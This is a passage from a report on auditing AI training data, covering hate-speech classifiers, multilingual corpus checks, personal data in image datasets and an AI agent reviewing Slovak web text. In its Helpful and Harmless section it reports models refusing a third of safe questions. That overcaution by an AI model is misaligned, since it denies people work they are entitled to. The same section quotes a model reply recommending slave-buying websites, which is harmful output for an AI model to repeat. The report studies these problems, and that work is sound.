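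Elasticsearch builds a full-text index, which works like the index of a book. It goes through the dataset once and records which documents contain each word and at which positions. To find a phrase, it looks up each word and keeps the documents where the words appear one after another in the right order. This takes a fraction of a second because the software doesn't reread the text. It can also reduce words to a stem, so that a search for "climates" finds "climate", or run a fuzzy search that allows one or two wrong letters. It ranks the results by giving more weight to rare words and to documents that use the searched words often.

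| Language | Text | Index | Phrase search, average | Fuzzy search, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 634 GB | 400 GB | 0.09 s | 3.5 s |
| French | 515 GB | 313 GB | 0.19 s | 2.1 s |
| Italian | 329 GB | 196 GB | 0.07 s | 1.2 s |
| Swiss German | 0.1 GB | 0.4 GB | 0.01 s | 0.04 s |

Indexing the German text took nearly eight hours on a Swiss supercomputer. Fuzzy searches in German and French took longer than two seconds, although the report's abstract puts all searches under that time.

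Altemir Marinas and colleagues present the index as an advance on audits of small samples, such as Luccioni and Viviano's, which covered 1% of Common Crawl's files. The index does improve on that audit, but the Post had already searched a complete index, and Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues had built a platform for analysing whole text datasets (*What's In My Big Data?*, 2023).

A complete index can show that a phrase is absent, which neither a spot check nor LAION's search page can do. If an exact search finds nothing, the phrase is almost certainly not in the indexed text. Altemir Marinas and colleagues tested this by searching the Swiss German index for random passages from the dataset. They found 98.7% of single words, all of the 10-word and 100-word passages, and 99.5% of the 300-word ones. Misses are therefore rare, at least for wording the auditor already has. The searches for abusive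 language used a published dictionary of slurs and insults, with 53 terms for German and only 24 for Italian.

The hit counts are less reliable. In German, searches for documents containing any word from a dictionary entry returned 7,755 hits on average. One entry is "halt die Fresse", roughly "shut your trap", and "die" is a German word for "the", so that search alone should match millions of documents. Elasticsearch stops counting at 10,000 hits by default, and every average in the report is below that. The larger counts are probably minimums, so an auditor who wanted a total would have to change the setting.

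A search hit can be weak evidence that a page is objectionable. The top results for "halt die Fresse" include a translation page, a humour wiki and a mug with the phrase printed on it. For English, the team searched three randomly chosen parts of the 95 in a FineWeb edition selected for educational value. Two of the nine results printed for "vaccines cause autism" assert the claim in the quoted text. The others deny it, criticise it or report on court cases about it. A search for "transtrenders", a derogatory term for some transgender people, returned several pages that object to the word, as well as the website of an investment firm called Transtrend.

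## Estimating rates with automated classifiers

To estimate how common hateful or sexual pages are, auditors run a classifier over a random sample and report the share it flags. The sample is usually far too large for people to read. With millions of pages in it, chance hardly affects the result, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the classifier.

### Three detectors on one crawl

Luccioni and Viviano published an early audit of this kind in 2021. They took a random 1% of the files in Common Crawl's archive for November and December 2020, which holds 2.6 billion pages. Filtering by language left them with 5,835,339 pages, which they checked for hate speech in three ways:

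- HateSonar, a statistical classifier trained on posts from Twitter and web forums, flagged 4.02% of the pages.
- Delimit, a neural network trained on Twitter and Reddit posts, flagged 5.24%.
- A count of terms from Hatebase, a list of hateful expressions, flagged the 6.38% of pages that had three or more.

Luccioni and Viviano describe these proportions as similar, but the methods found different instances of clear hate speech. The term count picked up racial slurs. HateSonar also found debates about racial supremacy, and many of the pages Delimit flagged were pornographic and mentioned violence against particular ethnic groups. From the totals alone, the share of pages flagged by at least one method could be anywhere from 6.38% to 15.64%, whereas the margin of error from sampling is only about 0.02 percentage points.

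The cut-off affects the rate even more than the choice of detector does. Counting every page with at least one Hatebase term raises the rate to 17.78%, and requiring ten lowers it to 1.16%. For sexual content, the auditors had only a list of words from adult websites. They found at least one of these words on 2.36% of pages, three or more on 1.36%, and ten or more on 0.73%.

Luccioni and Viviano also tested a common quality filter. A language model trained on good text, such as Wikipedia, computes each page's perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts the words. Curators treat low perplexity as a sign of quality. Luccioni and Viviano sorted their pages into thirds by perplexity.

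| Share of pages flagged | All pages | Best third | Worst third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual words, three or more | 1.36% | 0.42% | 3.11% |
| Hatebase terms, three or more | 6.38% | 6.19% | 8.26% |
| HateSonar | 4.02% | 3.47% | 5.09% |
| Delimit | 5.24% | 5.77% | 5.66% |

Keeping only the best third would cut the rate of sexual content by more than two thirds, but the rate of hate speech would hardly change. As measured with Delimit, it would rise slightly. This is presumably because a fluent racist essay is as predictable to the model as any other fluent essay.

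### The Hate Content Rate

Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, compared image captions from LAION-400M with those from LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. They sampled 100,000 captions from each of LAION-400M's 32 files and each of LAION-2B-en's 128 files, for totals of 3.2 million and 12.8 million.

An open-source toolkit called pysentimiento gave each caption three scores between 0 and 1, for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech. The Hate Content Rate (HCR) at a threshold *t* is the percentage of captions that score above it:

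HCR(*t*) = 100 × (captions scoring above *t*) / (captions in the sample)

The main version counts a caption if any of its three scores exceeds 0.5. By this measure, the rate was 0.298% in LAION-400M and 0.344% in LAION-2B-en.

The abstract reports that hateful content increased by "nearly 12%", which is a relative increase. The rate rose by 0.046 percentage points, or 46 more flagged captions in every 100,000. Dividing the larger dataset's rate by the smaller one's gives a relative increase of about 15%. Birhane and colleagues got their lower figure by comparing the bottom of the 95% interval for the larger dataset (0.341%) with the top of the interval for the smaller one (0.304%), so it is a cautious estimate with respect to sampling error. They also note that extrapolating from LAION-400M gives at most 7.1 million flagged captions in LAION-2B-en, whereas the measured rate implies at least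 7.9 million.

The larger dataset has the higher rate at every threshold, but both rates depend on the threshold chosen. At the lowest thresholds shown, the rate for hateful speech alone is about 0.6% in the smaller dataset and 0.7% in the larger, roughly double the rates at 0.5.

Birhane and colleagues conclude that scale makes hateful content worse. The cause must lie in how the curators built the larger dataset, not in its size alone, since a random fifth of LAION-2B-en would have the same rate of hateful content as the whole. The auditors suggest that the collection may have drawn on lower-quality parts of Common Crawl, and note that LAION had lowered its CLIP threshold from 0.3 to 0.28. With only two datasets to compare, nobody can tell how much each factor contributed.

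### Hateful captions on harmless images

LAION's NSFW classifier uses only the image, and its curators recommended dropping images that score 0.5 or more. In their LAION-2B-en sample, Birhane and colleagues found that 6.25% of the images this filter would drop had a caption that pysentimiento scored above 0.5 for hate, compared with 0.24% of the images it would keep.

The captions that the filter removes are therefore hateful at a high rate, but most captions belong to images it keeps. Together with the overall rate of 0.344%, these percentages imply that the filter would drop around 1.7% of the pairs and keep about two thirds of the captions flagged as hateful. The correlation between the hate score and the NSFW score was only 0.227. When the auditors read through the pairs, they found extremely abusive captions, some about sexual violence against women, attached to inoffensive pictures.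 As in the 2021 audit of LAION-400M, they recommend screening the text as well as the images.

None of this contradicts LAION's stated procedure, because the NSFW tags describe images and LAION had not committed to removing hateful captions. But a user who dropped every tagged image would have been wrong to assume that the remaining text was clean.

### Where hate detectors go wrong

The detector was trained on HatEval, a set of tweets from a 2019 research competition, according to its model card, pysentimiento's *Hate Speech detection in English*. HatEval covers only hatred of women and immigrants, and its annotators labelled hatred of other groups, such as men, as not hateful. *Cross-lingual Zero- and Few-shot Hate Speech Detection Utilising Frozen Transformer Language Models* (2020) reports that HatEval contains about 13,000 English tweets, 42% of them hateful. Detectors in the competition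 averaged an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of only 45% in English, compared with 68% in Spanish.

Birhane and colleagues illustrate the scores with two captions. One reads like a partisan headline, claiming that Biden's spending will go to illegal immigrants, and scored 0.902 for hate. The other appears to describe a sadomasochistic scene and scored 0.967. Both are unpleasant, but it is debatable whether either is hate speech.

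Similar doubts apply to most such detectors. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) drew 240,000 tweets at random from one day in September 2022, in eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and had three people label each one. On average, 0.7% were hateful. In their tests, publicly available detectors had an average precision (precision averaged over all levels of recall) of 40% on the usual academic test sets and 9.4% on the random tweets. Some drop is inevitable when hate is rarer, but the detectors also confused hate with ordinary insults and swearing, and flagged tweets that quoted someone else's hateful remark to question it.

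Dialect can also cause false alarms. Birhane and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber that classifiers trained on hate speech datasets label tweets in African-American English as abusive much more often than other tweets. Older texts can trigger false alarms too. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) ran a detector made for web text on public-domain books and newspapers, mostly from the 18th and 19th centuries. It gave higher scores to passages with many capital letters and to harmless uses of words like "army". In one newspaper collection, every use of "bitch" they found referred to a dog or another animal. They built their own detector, Celadon, and the curators of the collection used it to filter the data before release. *Common Corpus* (2025) cautions that Celadon may not work on web text.

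Another problem with the large language models that recent audits use as detectors is that they may have been trained on the tests used to measure their accuracy. *Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026) searched version 1.7 of Dolma, an open training dataset, for the test texts of three hate speech benchmarks and found 34% to 60% of them, with HatEval the worst affected.

*HateDay* gives a rough idea of a plausible error rate. The best detector did not exceed 50% on both precision and recall in any of its languages or countries. At a prevalence of 0.7%, a detector that reached 50% on both would wrongly flag 0.35% of clean tweets, which is about the same as the entire HCR of either LAION dataset. The rates of 0.298% and 0.344% therefore can't be used to estimate how much hate speech the captions contain, because false alarms might account for nearly all of the flagged captions.

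The difference between the two rates is more reliable. If the detector has the same error rates on both datasets, the false alarms largely cancel out, and the true gap in prevalence is at least the measured 0.046 points. But a 0.05-point increase in the false positive rate would be enough to produce the whole gap. This could happen if the looser CLIP threshold let in more captions that the detector wrongly flags. Birhane and colleagues did not measure the detector's error rates on either dataset's captions, and they ask others to repeat the comparison with different detectors.

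Luccioni and Viviano's hate speech rates are also sensitive to small detector errors, because web pages are longer than tweets and give a detector more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flagged 0.35% of clean tweet-sized passages, it would flag at least one passage in about 4% of clean pages twelve passages long. Their figures for sexual content are more credible, since a page with ten words from a pornographic vocabulary is rarely about anything else.

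### Toxic and topical pages

In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) tried to deal with quotation and medical text. They divided harm into five categories and, within each, separated "toxic" pages, which promote the harm, from "topical" pages, which discuss it. For example, a page that romanticises suicide is toxic and a page on suicide prevention is topical. They wrote a long prompt explaining the distinction and used it to have OpenAI's GPT-4o classify a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. They do not say which Common Crawl snapshot or FineWeb release they used.

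| Toxic pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Ideological harm, such as misinformation | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Any of these | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| *Topical pages, any category* | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The 0.2% rate for hate and violence in Common Crawl is far below the 4% to 6% that Luccioni and Viviano's detectors flagged. The crawls and definitions differ, but a gap this wide suggests that most of the pages flagged earlier only mentioned hateful things or used crude language. The two audits' rates for sexual content are much closer.

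Mendu and colleagues blame weak keyword filters for the toxic pages left in C4 and FineWeb. This is fair for C4, but FineWeb's curators filtered by blocklists of web addresses, as Arnett and colleagues describe. FineWeb's higher rate of sexual content is therefore little evidence about keyword filters.

The audit gives enough figures to attempt the Rogan-Gladen correction for detector error. Two experts labelled a test set of 491 pages, on which the prompt had a recall of 0.79 and a precision of 0.87 for toxic content. The set has 167 toxic labels across the five categories. If each belongs to a different page, the prompt caught about 132 toxic pages and wrongly flagged about 20 of the other 324, a false positive rate of 6.1%. For Common Crawl the correction then gives

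(0.041 − 0.061) / (0.79 − 0.061) ≈ −0.027

or a prevalence of minus 2.7%, which is impossible. Some pages probably have two labels, which would lower the 6.1%, but the main trouble is the test set. The researchers had filled it with difficult pages, many of them topical, and a detector makes fewer mistakes on an ordinary crawl full of shops and recipes. In fact the false positive rate there can't be higher than the share of pages flagged, so it is at most 4.1% for Common Crawl and 2.1% for C4.

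Since the true false positive rate is unknown, the best one can do is try several, keeping recall at 0.79.

| Assumed false positive rate | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.2% | 2.7% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 4.0% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| 2% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 2.5% |

At 2%, Common Crawl and FineWeb still have a substantial share of toxic pages, but C4 has almost none, so C4's total of 2.1% is the least reliable of the three.

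FineWeb's total is also uncertain, because its largest category, self-inflicted harm (which includes extreme dieting), had only 12 toxic labels in the test set, and 41% of the prompt's flags in that category were wrong. FineWeb also has three times as many topical pages as Common Crawl, and the researchers found that the prompt tends to confuse topical and toxic pages when a page reports a hateful statement without endorsing it. If the prompt mislabelled one topical page in ten as toxic, that would add about a percentage point to FineWeb's toxic rate but only a third of a point to Common Crawl's. The small difference between their totals may therefore understate how much cleaner FineWeb is.

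Using a different model with the prompt would also change the results. The same prompt caught only 23% of the toxic test pages when run on the open model Gemma 2 27B.

### Extremist documents in Dolma

Dolma is an English dataset of three trillion tokens that the Allen Institute for AI made for its OLMo language models. According to *Dolma* (2024), the curators tried to remove toxic content by training one small classifier for hate and another for NSFW text, then deleting any sentence in the web pages if it scored above a threshold. They tested a threshold of 0.4, which removed 5.5% to 7.3% of the text, and one of 0.0004, which removed 29.1% to 34.9%. Models trained on the more strictly filtered text generally did better, but the curators chose 0.4 because the stricter threshold would have left the dataset smaller than they wanted. They promised stricter thresholds for later versions.

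Few curators say openly that they settled for a weaker filter. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) proposes a standard "report card" showing the full distribution of safety scores in a sample of the data, so that readers could see how much of the sample falls on either side of any threshold. Birhane and colleagues similarly ask curators to publish raw scores from several detectors and let users set their own thresholds.

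Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, measured how much extremist speech the filter had left in Dolma. They drew 200,000 documents at random and had four language models look for such speech under three definitions, from the British government and the scholars J.M. Berger and Alex Schmid. Under Berger's definition, which centres on hostility towards an out-group, Llama 3.3 flagged 1,356 documents and Gemma 4 flagged 301. Under the British definition, the two models flagged 587 and 195. The choice of model therefore changed the count by a factor of three or more, even though the documents and instructions were the same.

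A second check by another model, GPT-4o mini, rejected most of the flags and brought the counts closer together, to between 176 and 286 for Berger's definition. Mattheis, an expert on extremism, then read 30 of the documents that both Gemma and GPT-4o mini had flagged. Ten were extremist and six more were hate speech. The rest included news reports and political discussions that were impossible to judge out of context. The auditors concluded that about half of the roughly 200 remaining documents were genuine, or one in 2,000 of the documents sampled. At that rate, some five billion documents would contain about 2.5 million genuine cases. The auditors claim only "hundreds of thousands", to allow for a tenfold overcount.

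That cautious version holds even if the classifiers are unreliable. Sixteen confirmed documents in a random sample of 200,000 correspond to 400,000 in five billion, with a 95% lower limit of around 230,000. The figure depends on one expert's judgement of what counts as extremist or hateful. The presence of these documents means the filtering fell short of the curators' aim of removing hate, but it is what one would expect from a filter that its makers knowingly set to be permissive.

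### Toxic sentences in a children's corpus

BabyLM is a research competition for language models trained on about as many words as a child hears, up to 100 million. Its dataset mixes speech addressed to children, children's books and film subtitles with general sources such as Wikipedia. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) ran two existing classifiers over the 2023 version. The classifiers flagged 3.12% of its sentences as toxic and 0.55% as hateful. The rates were 0.95% and 0.34% in a mixture of Wikipedia and books resembling the training data of BERT, an older Google model.

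Subtitles contain more swearing than encyclopaedia articles, so the classifiers may be reacting partly to casual speech. The gap in hate speech is small enough for a modest difference in false positives to explain it. The toxic rate is harder to explain in these ways, and the researchers also found blatantly racist and sexualised terms. Clean language was not part of the sources' description, though a reader might well expect it in material for children. The organisers accepted the criticism and released a "detoxified" dataset for the 2026 competition, based on the 2024 and 2025 versions and announced in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026).

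## Checking random samples by hand

People can usually tell a threat from a news report about one, which many classifiers can't, but they read slowly. Hand audits therefore use samples of a hundred to a few thousand items instead of millions, so sampling error is large enough to matter. Reviewers also disagree, and careful auditors measure how often.

### A hundred lines per language

Multilingual datasets consist of many separate corpora, one for each language or pair of languages. A curator who labels a corpus with a language claims that its text is in that language. In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) tested this claim for 205 corpora from five public datasets. Each corpus in OSCAR and mC4, the multilingual counterpart of C4, contains text in one language. The corpora in CCAligned, WikiMatrix and ParaCrawl 7.1 contain pairs of sentences that should be translations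 of each other, usually with English on one side.

The curators of all five datasets had relied on automatic language detectors. They had judged the results mainly by training models on the data and testing them, mostly in larger languages. For most of the small languages, nobody had published a check of the sentences themselves.

Kreutzer and colleagues took 100 random lines from each corpus, or all of them if there were fewer. They recruited 51 volunteers with a good command of about 70 languages between them, and one volunteer rated each line as one of the following:

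- Correct, meaning that the line is in the right language and, for pairs, that the translation is acceptable. Single words and boilerplate such as "Reference number: 13634" also count, under separate codes.
- Incorrect translation, where both sentences are in the right language but mean different things.
- Wrong language.
- Not language, such as a string of symbols or a product code.

They asked the volunteers to be forgiving, because they wanted an upper limit on quality.

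| Dataset | Corpora checked | No correct lines | Under half correct | Average correct, all corpora equal | Average correct, weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 65 | 7 | 44 | 29% | 54% |
| ParaCrawl 7.1 | 21 | 0 | 4 | 76% | 83% |
| WikiMatrix | 20 | 1 | 19 | 24% | 51% |
| OSCAR | 51 | 7 | 11 | 87% | 99% |
| mC4 | 48 | 0 | 9 | 72% | 93% |

In 15 of the 205 corpora the volunteers found no correct lines, and in 87 fewer than half the lines were correct. The abstract describes the 15 as having "no usable text", which is slightly too strong. By the rule of three, a corpus with no correct lines in a sample of 100 could still have up to 3% correct lines overall, though so few would hardly make it useful. A few of the 87 could actually be at least half correct, since a sample of 100 lines from a corpus that is exactly half correct will typically contain between 40 and 60 correct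 lines.

These totals combine two kinds of fault. In WikiMatrix, an average of 6% of the pairs were in the wrong language, but 68% were mismatched. For example, one English sentence names Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK, while its Dutch "translation" names Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands. The count is lower if only the language label is considered. In eight corpora, most of the lines were in the wrong language, and in another 21, most were not language at all.

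In some corpora, almost all the text was mislabelled. Much of mC4's Shona, a language of Zimbabwe and Mozambique, was really Kinyarwanda, and much of its Hawaiian was Twi, a language of Ghana. When a detector has no category for a language, it labels the text as a language that looks similar. In a sixth dataset, JW300, Kreutzer and colleagues found 48 corpora labelled with sign-language codes that contained text in languages such as English and Spanish. The likely cause was the sign-language videos on the source pages.

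The last two columns of the table help explain why these faults had gone unreported. English makes up 43% of the sentences in OSCAR, and a random line from mC4 has a 63% chance of coming from one of its eight largest languages, all of them nearly perfect. An auditor who drew one random sample from the whole of mC4 would have found that about 93% of the lines were fine. This would have been true, and no help to anyone who wanted the Shona. (The equal-weight averages have a bias of their own, because the auditors deliberately included the smallest corpora.)

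The curators seem to have run the language detectors as they described, even though the contents of the corpora don't match their labels. A better detector would only partly fix this. When Kreutzer and colleagues tried a stronger one on the worst CCAligned corpora, the median share of usable pairs rose from 14% to 44%, but recall fell by 77.5%. They advise curators not to release corpora with almost no text in the named language, because the label could lead people to think a usable resource exists.

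Curators could have found most of these faults before release with little work. A volunteer needed between two minutes and two hours to check a corpus, so checking all 205 would take at most about 410 hours. Volunteers who did not speak the language could also do some of the checking. Using dictionaries and web searches, they agreed with proficient speakers on 79% of CCAligned lines when they only had to say whether a line was correct.

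The faults probably affected models too. A translation model trained on WikiMatrix, CCAligned and similar data tended to do better in languages where the volunteers had found more correct lines (a rank correlation of 0.44 across 21 languages), although its performance correlated more strongly with the amount of data (0.66).

### Resumes in CommonPool

The curators of CommonPool promised much less than curators who label their data by language. In their datasheet for the April 2023 release, quoted by Hong and colleagues, they warned that "it is highly likely that there is sensitive data in the dataset", including information that identifies people. Their main privacy measure was face blurring, which the download script applies by default. They wrote that they wanted to "prevent making sensitive content more accessible".

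Hong and colleagues audited the "small" edition, which has 12.8 million pairs drawn at random from the full 12.8 billion, or exactly one in a thousand. That is still far too many to look at, so they had software pick out candidates and then inspected those by eye. For resumes, they worked in three steps:

1. Software read any text in the images. The auditors searched this text for terms such as "resume", "curriculum vitae" and "cover letter", and excluded images with filler text such as "lorem ipsum". This gave 3,770 candidates, of which 3,634 downloaded successfully.
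2. They looked at each image and dropped those that did not show a legible resume or that clearly belonged to an invented person. This left 805.
3. They searched for each person online, mostly on LinkedIn, and kept a resume only if at least three details matched, such as a middle name, a job title or a graduation year. This left 168.

Because the sample is a thousandth of the dataset, the best estimate for the whole dataset is 168 × 1,000 = 168,000. The usual 95% margin of error on the sample count is 1.96 × √168, or about 25, which gives a range of about 143,000 to 193,000 for the whole dataset.

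Hong and colleagues published a wider range, 136,000 to 200,000, because they applied a Bonferroni correction. An auditor who reports several 95% intervals has a greater than 5% chance that at least one of them is wrong, and the correction widens each interval to compensate. Their figures fit a correction for three intervals, which raises the multiplier from 1.96 to about 2.39:

168 ± 2.39 × √168 ≈ 168 ± 31

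This gives 137 to 199, and rounding outwards and multiplying by 1,000 gives the published range.

The range accounts only for sampling error. It covers only resumes that this search would find and this check would confirm, so CommonPool could contain more than 200,000. The search terms were in English, and the text-reading software recognised only about 68% of the words in a test on 100 images. A search of the captions found about 14,000 more candidates, which were too many to check.

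The third step also removed many resumes that were probably real. The 805 that passed the second step would scale up to about 805,000. Requiring a public profile makes each case more certain, but someone without a LinkedIn page faces just as much risk from having a home address in a training dataset.

Most of the 168 resumes included contact details. Some also listed the person's disability, religion, government identification number, or children's birth dates. Elsewhere in the sample, the auditors found passports, driver's licences, and credit cards with the holder's name and security code.

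None of this contradicts the datasheet, where the curators warned that the dataset was highly likely to contain sensitive data. Blurring faces does not remove addresses, and the curators did not claim that it made the data anonymous, though a reader might have assumed so. The warning is weak because it would be equally true of a dataset with a hundred resumes and one with a million.

### Faces that the blurring missed

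In the curators' published test, their face detector had a recall of 90.53% and a precision of 75.87%. Hong and colleagues ran a second detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 random images and found 1,445 in which it detected a face and the curators' detector did not. They looked at all 1,445 and found real human faces in 854, drawings or cartoons in 357, and no face in 234.

Scaling 854 in 100,000 up to 12.8 billion images gives about 109 million images, with a range of 100 to 119 million after the same correction.

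Those hundred million unblurred faces are fewer than expected from the curators' own figures, so they don't show that the safeguard worked worse than documented. The curators' detector flagged about 25,000 of the 100,000 images. At a precision of 75.87%, about 19,000 of these had a real face. If those 19,000 are 90.53% of all the images with faces, about 21,000 images had faces and the detector missed about 2,000 of them. At that rate, it would miss around 250 million images across CommonPool.

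This figure is rough, since the curators may have measured recall per face rather than per image. The audit found fewer, as expected, because it counted only faces that Rekognition caught in images where the curators' detector had found none. The documentation already implied that some faces would be missed, but the audit did the multiplication, confirmed that missed faces exist, and examined what they show. Most were smaller than 400 square pixels, about 20 by 20, which makes many of them hard to recognise. But 52 of the 854 images also gave a name, and 48 clearly showed a child under 13.

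CommonPool's blurring procedure worked as documented, but other features of the dataset are harder to reconcile with the stated aim of not making sensitive content more accessible. The curators distribute the coordinates of every detected face, so a user can switch off the blurring and cut the faces out. The download script also extracts the data that cameras store inside image files. The auditors checked 5,000 images with location tags and found precise geographic coordinates in 28.6% of them. About 6% of the images with coordinates also had a full name in the stored data. Anyone could already have opened these files one at a time, but the script collects the names and places into a table.

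### "Harmless" replies that were only less harmful

In 2022 Anthropic released its Helpful and Harmless dataset, a collection of human preferences that developers have used to train more than 200 models. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited it in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*. For the harmless part, they report, crowdworkers tried to provoke a language model into saying something harmful, then marked the more harmful of two replies. The other became the "chosen" reply. Anthropic deliberately gave the crowdworkers no definition of harm, to get more varied conversations.

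Chehbouni and colleagues did all the rating themselves. They read 400 conversations to work out a set of categories, then judged a random 10% of the 42,000 chosen conversations:

- 11.8% were acceptable. The model refused for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request.
- 44.5% were unhelpful. They did no harm because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense.
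- 43.7% were harmful. The model answered the harmful request or insulted a minority, and the crowdworker chose this reply because the other was worse.

In one conversation from the harmful group, a user asks how to pay an illegal immigrant off the books, and the model recommends websites for buying a slave.

With about 4,200 conversations, sampling error is only about 1.5 percentage points. Differences of judgement are a bigger problem. When the team rated 400 conversations a second time, Cohen's kappa was 0.50, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With categories of these sizes, that means the raters agreed on about 70% of the conversations. In one disputed case, the model wrote that it would prefer the Black Lives Matter movement to be less confrontational. One rater called this harmful and another called it acceptable.

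The number of harmful conversations hardly changed between the two ratings (162 and 170), so the overall percentages are steadier than the individual judgments. But the raters all belonged to one research team, and a team with different politics might have judged harm differently.

How far the data falls short depends on what "harmless" means. Chehbouni and colleagues take Anthropic's goal to be replies like those in their acceptable group, and only about one in eight meets that standard. If a harmless reply is one that does no harm, the failed replies count too, and the share rises to 56%. If the dataset only records which of two replies was less harmful, a harmful reply was correctly chosen whenever the other was worse. The crowdworkers could not reject both, so some harmful replies were bound to end up in the chosen column. A developer who read "harmless" as a description of each reply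 was relying more on the dataset's name than on how it was made.

The categories also leave out normal answers to innocent questions, which are neither refusals nor failures nor harmful. Some crowdworkers asked such questions, such as what the model would write in alphabet soup. The audit does show that these questions are in the data, and their presence is another result of leaving harm undefined.

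Chehbouni and colleagues also trained small, older models on the dataset. After training on all of it, GPT-2 Large refused 61% of unsafe test questions, but also 34% of safe ones. After training on the helpful part alone, it refused almost nothing. The model trained on the whole dataset used the word "sorry" in 20% of its replies, compared with 0.1% for the other, and more often said it did not understand the question. This is what one would expect from a model that had learned from thousands of failed replies. But those failures can't be the only cause of the refusals, because removing every conversation whose prompt mentioned a term such as "Muslim" or "young" cut refusals of safe questions to 23%.

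### A blind check of an AI agent's findings

FineWeb2 extends FineWeb's filtering recipe to more than a thousand languages. Its curators acknowledged that they could not test each language and asked users to review the filtering for the languages they care about. Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, reviewed the Slovak filtering, using an AI agent to look for faults and a native speaker to judge what it found.

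They used a redistributed copy of the Slovak part with extra columns of language-detection results. It has 26,470,482 documents from crawls between 2013 and 2024. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, could query statistics about the documents freely but could read no more than 300 of them per run. Its instructions did not name any kind of fault to look for. For each problem it found, it had to write a selector, a database condition that picks out the affected documents. Three runs, which cost $2.21 to $2.84 each, produced seven different selectors.

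The speaker then read documents from each selection, mixed with randomly chosen ones. The speaker could not see a document's web address or the reason it was included. A document counted as defective if it was not mainly Slovak or was junk.

| Selection | Share of the dataset | Defective documents |
|---|---|---|
| Content farm on two free hosting domains | 5.32% | 14 of 19 |
| Adult spam, first selector | 0.39% | 16 of 19 |
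| Adult spam, second selector | 0.36% | 10 of 12 |
| Adult spam, third selector | 0.20% | 20 of 20 |
| Machine-translated health pages | 0.28% | 1 of 14 |
| Mixed Czech and Slovak | 0.17% | 17 of 21 |
| Czech labelled as Slovak | 0.12% | 9 of 17 |
| Random documents | | 2 of 25 |

Six of the seven findings passed the team's threshold, which required half the documents to be defective. These six cover only three separate problems, because the adult-spam selectors overlap and so do the Czech ones. The narrower Czech finding only just passed, and the 95% interval for its share of defective documents runs from 31% to 74%.

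The content farm is by far the largest problem. It consists of 1,408,437 pages on Google's free Firebase hosting, under names that combine a keyword about money with random letters. The pages are made of scraps of text about finance, news and other subjects. They are long, so they make up 12.3% of all the words in the dataset. At its peak in 2023, the farm supplied 38.7% of the documents from one crawl. The pages passed FineWeb2's filters because they looked like Slovak and were not near-copies of one another.

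The 5.32% figure comes from an exact count of pages on the two hosting domains, some of which may be ordinary websites. If 14 in 19 of the pages on these domains are defective, defective pages make up about 3.9% of the dataset, but because the speaker's sample is small, the share could be anywhere from 2.7% to 4.7%.

Blinding may explain why the finding was rejected. The agent had noticed that hundreds of unrelated sites carried the same health articles, at web addresses containing transliterated Russian. The speaker saw single pages of fluent Slovak with the addresses removed, and the guidelines accepted a decent translation as good text. The speaker also assigned most of these labels before the team clarified that a fluent page is junk if it exists only to place links or keywords, but later reviewed and kept them. Reading pages one at a time is a good way to judge their content, but it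 can't reveal that the same article appears on dozens of other sites.

Every document meets FineWeb2's published language-score threshold for Slovak, 0.667. The curators have an additional filter for languages that the detector confuses, but they used it only where they had measured contamination above 10%, and Slovak was not one of those languages. The Czech pages and the content farm are therefore consistent with the stated procedure, but they do not meet the aim of providing usable Slovak text.

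Šuppa and colleagues turned each selector into a test that anyone can run on a later version of the dataset. The test fails if the share of documents selected is more than 1.2 times the share they measured. The tests check all 26.5 million documents in 0.7 seconds because they use columns that FineWeb2's curators and the redistributor had already computed. Classifying every document with the same language model would cost between $12,000 and $90,000. The tests detect only known patterns, so they would miss a similar farm on another company's hosting.

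The dataset also fails a test of its metadata. A fourth run, with the stronger model Claude Opus 5, found that 10,691,128 documents, or 40.4%, have a language score above 1, which is impossible for a probability. The highest is 1.00001. The language detector adds 0.00001 to each probability so that it never takes the logarithm of zero, and FineWeb2's pipeline stores the result unchanged. The team found the same fault in 11 of the 12 FineWeb2 languages they tested. It does not damage any text, but it could cause errors for a user who treats the score as a probability.

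The team also tested whether the agent was worth its cost. They gave the same model the opening 400 characters of 300 documents, with no tools, and asked it to propose selectors. They repeated this with documents chosen in four simple ways:

| Method | Findings supported by the speaker | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 300 documents with the lowest language scores | 4 | $1.03 |
| 300 random documents | 2 | $1.22 |
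| 300 documents on which language detectors disagreed | 2 | $1.16 |
| 300 documents with the most near-copies | 2 | $1.06 |
| Agent, each of three runs | 2 to 3 | $2.21 to $2.84 |

The documents with the lowest language scores led to more supported findings than any run of the agent, at less than half the price. Even random documents were enough to expose the content farm, since 300 of them contain about 16 of its pages. The agent had the advantage of also measuring how common each problem was and working out how the pages had passed the filters. Only the agent had supported findings for the main group of adult-spam pages, while the documents with the lowest language scores led to a separate adult farm of 1,717 pages. But all three of the agent's selectors for adult spam rely on the dataset's existing profanity-count column, and sorting the documents by that column would have brought the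 same spam to the top.

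## Matching a dataset against lists of known material

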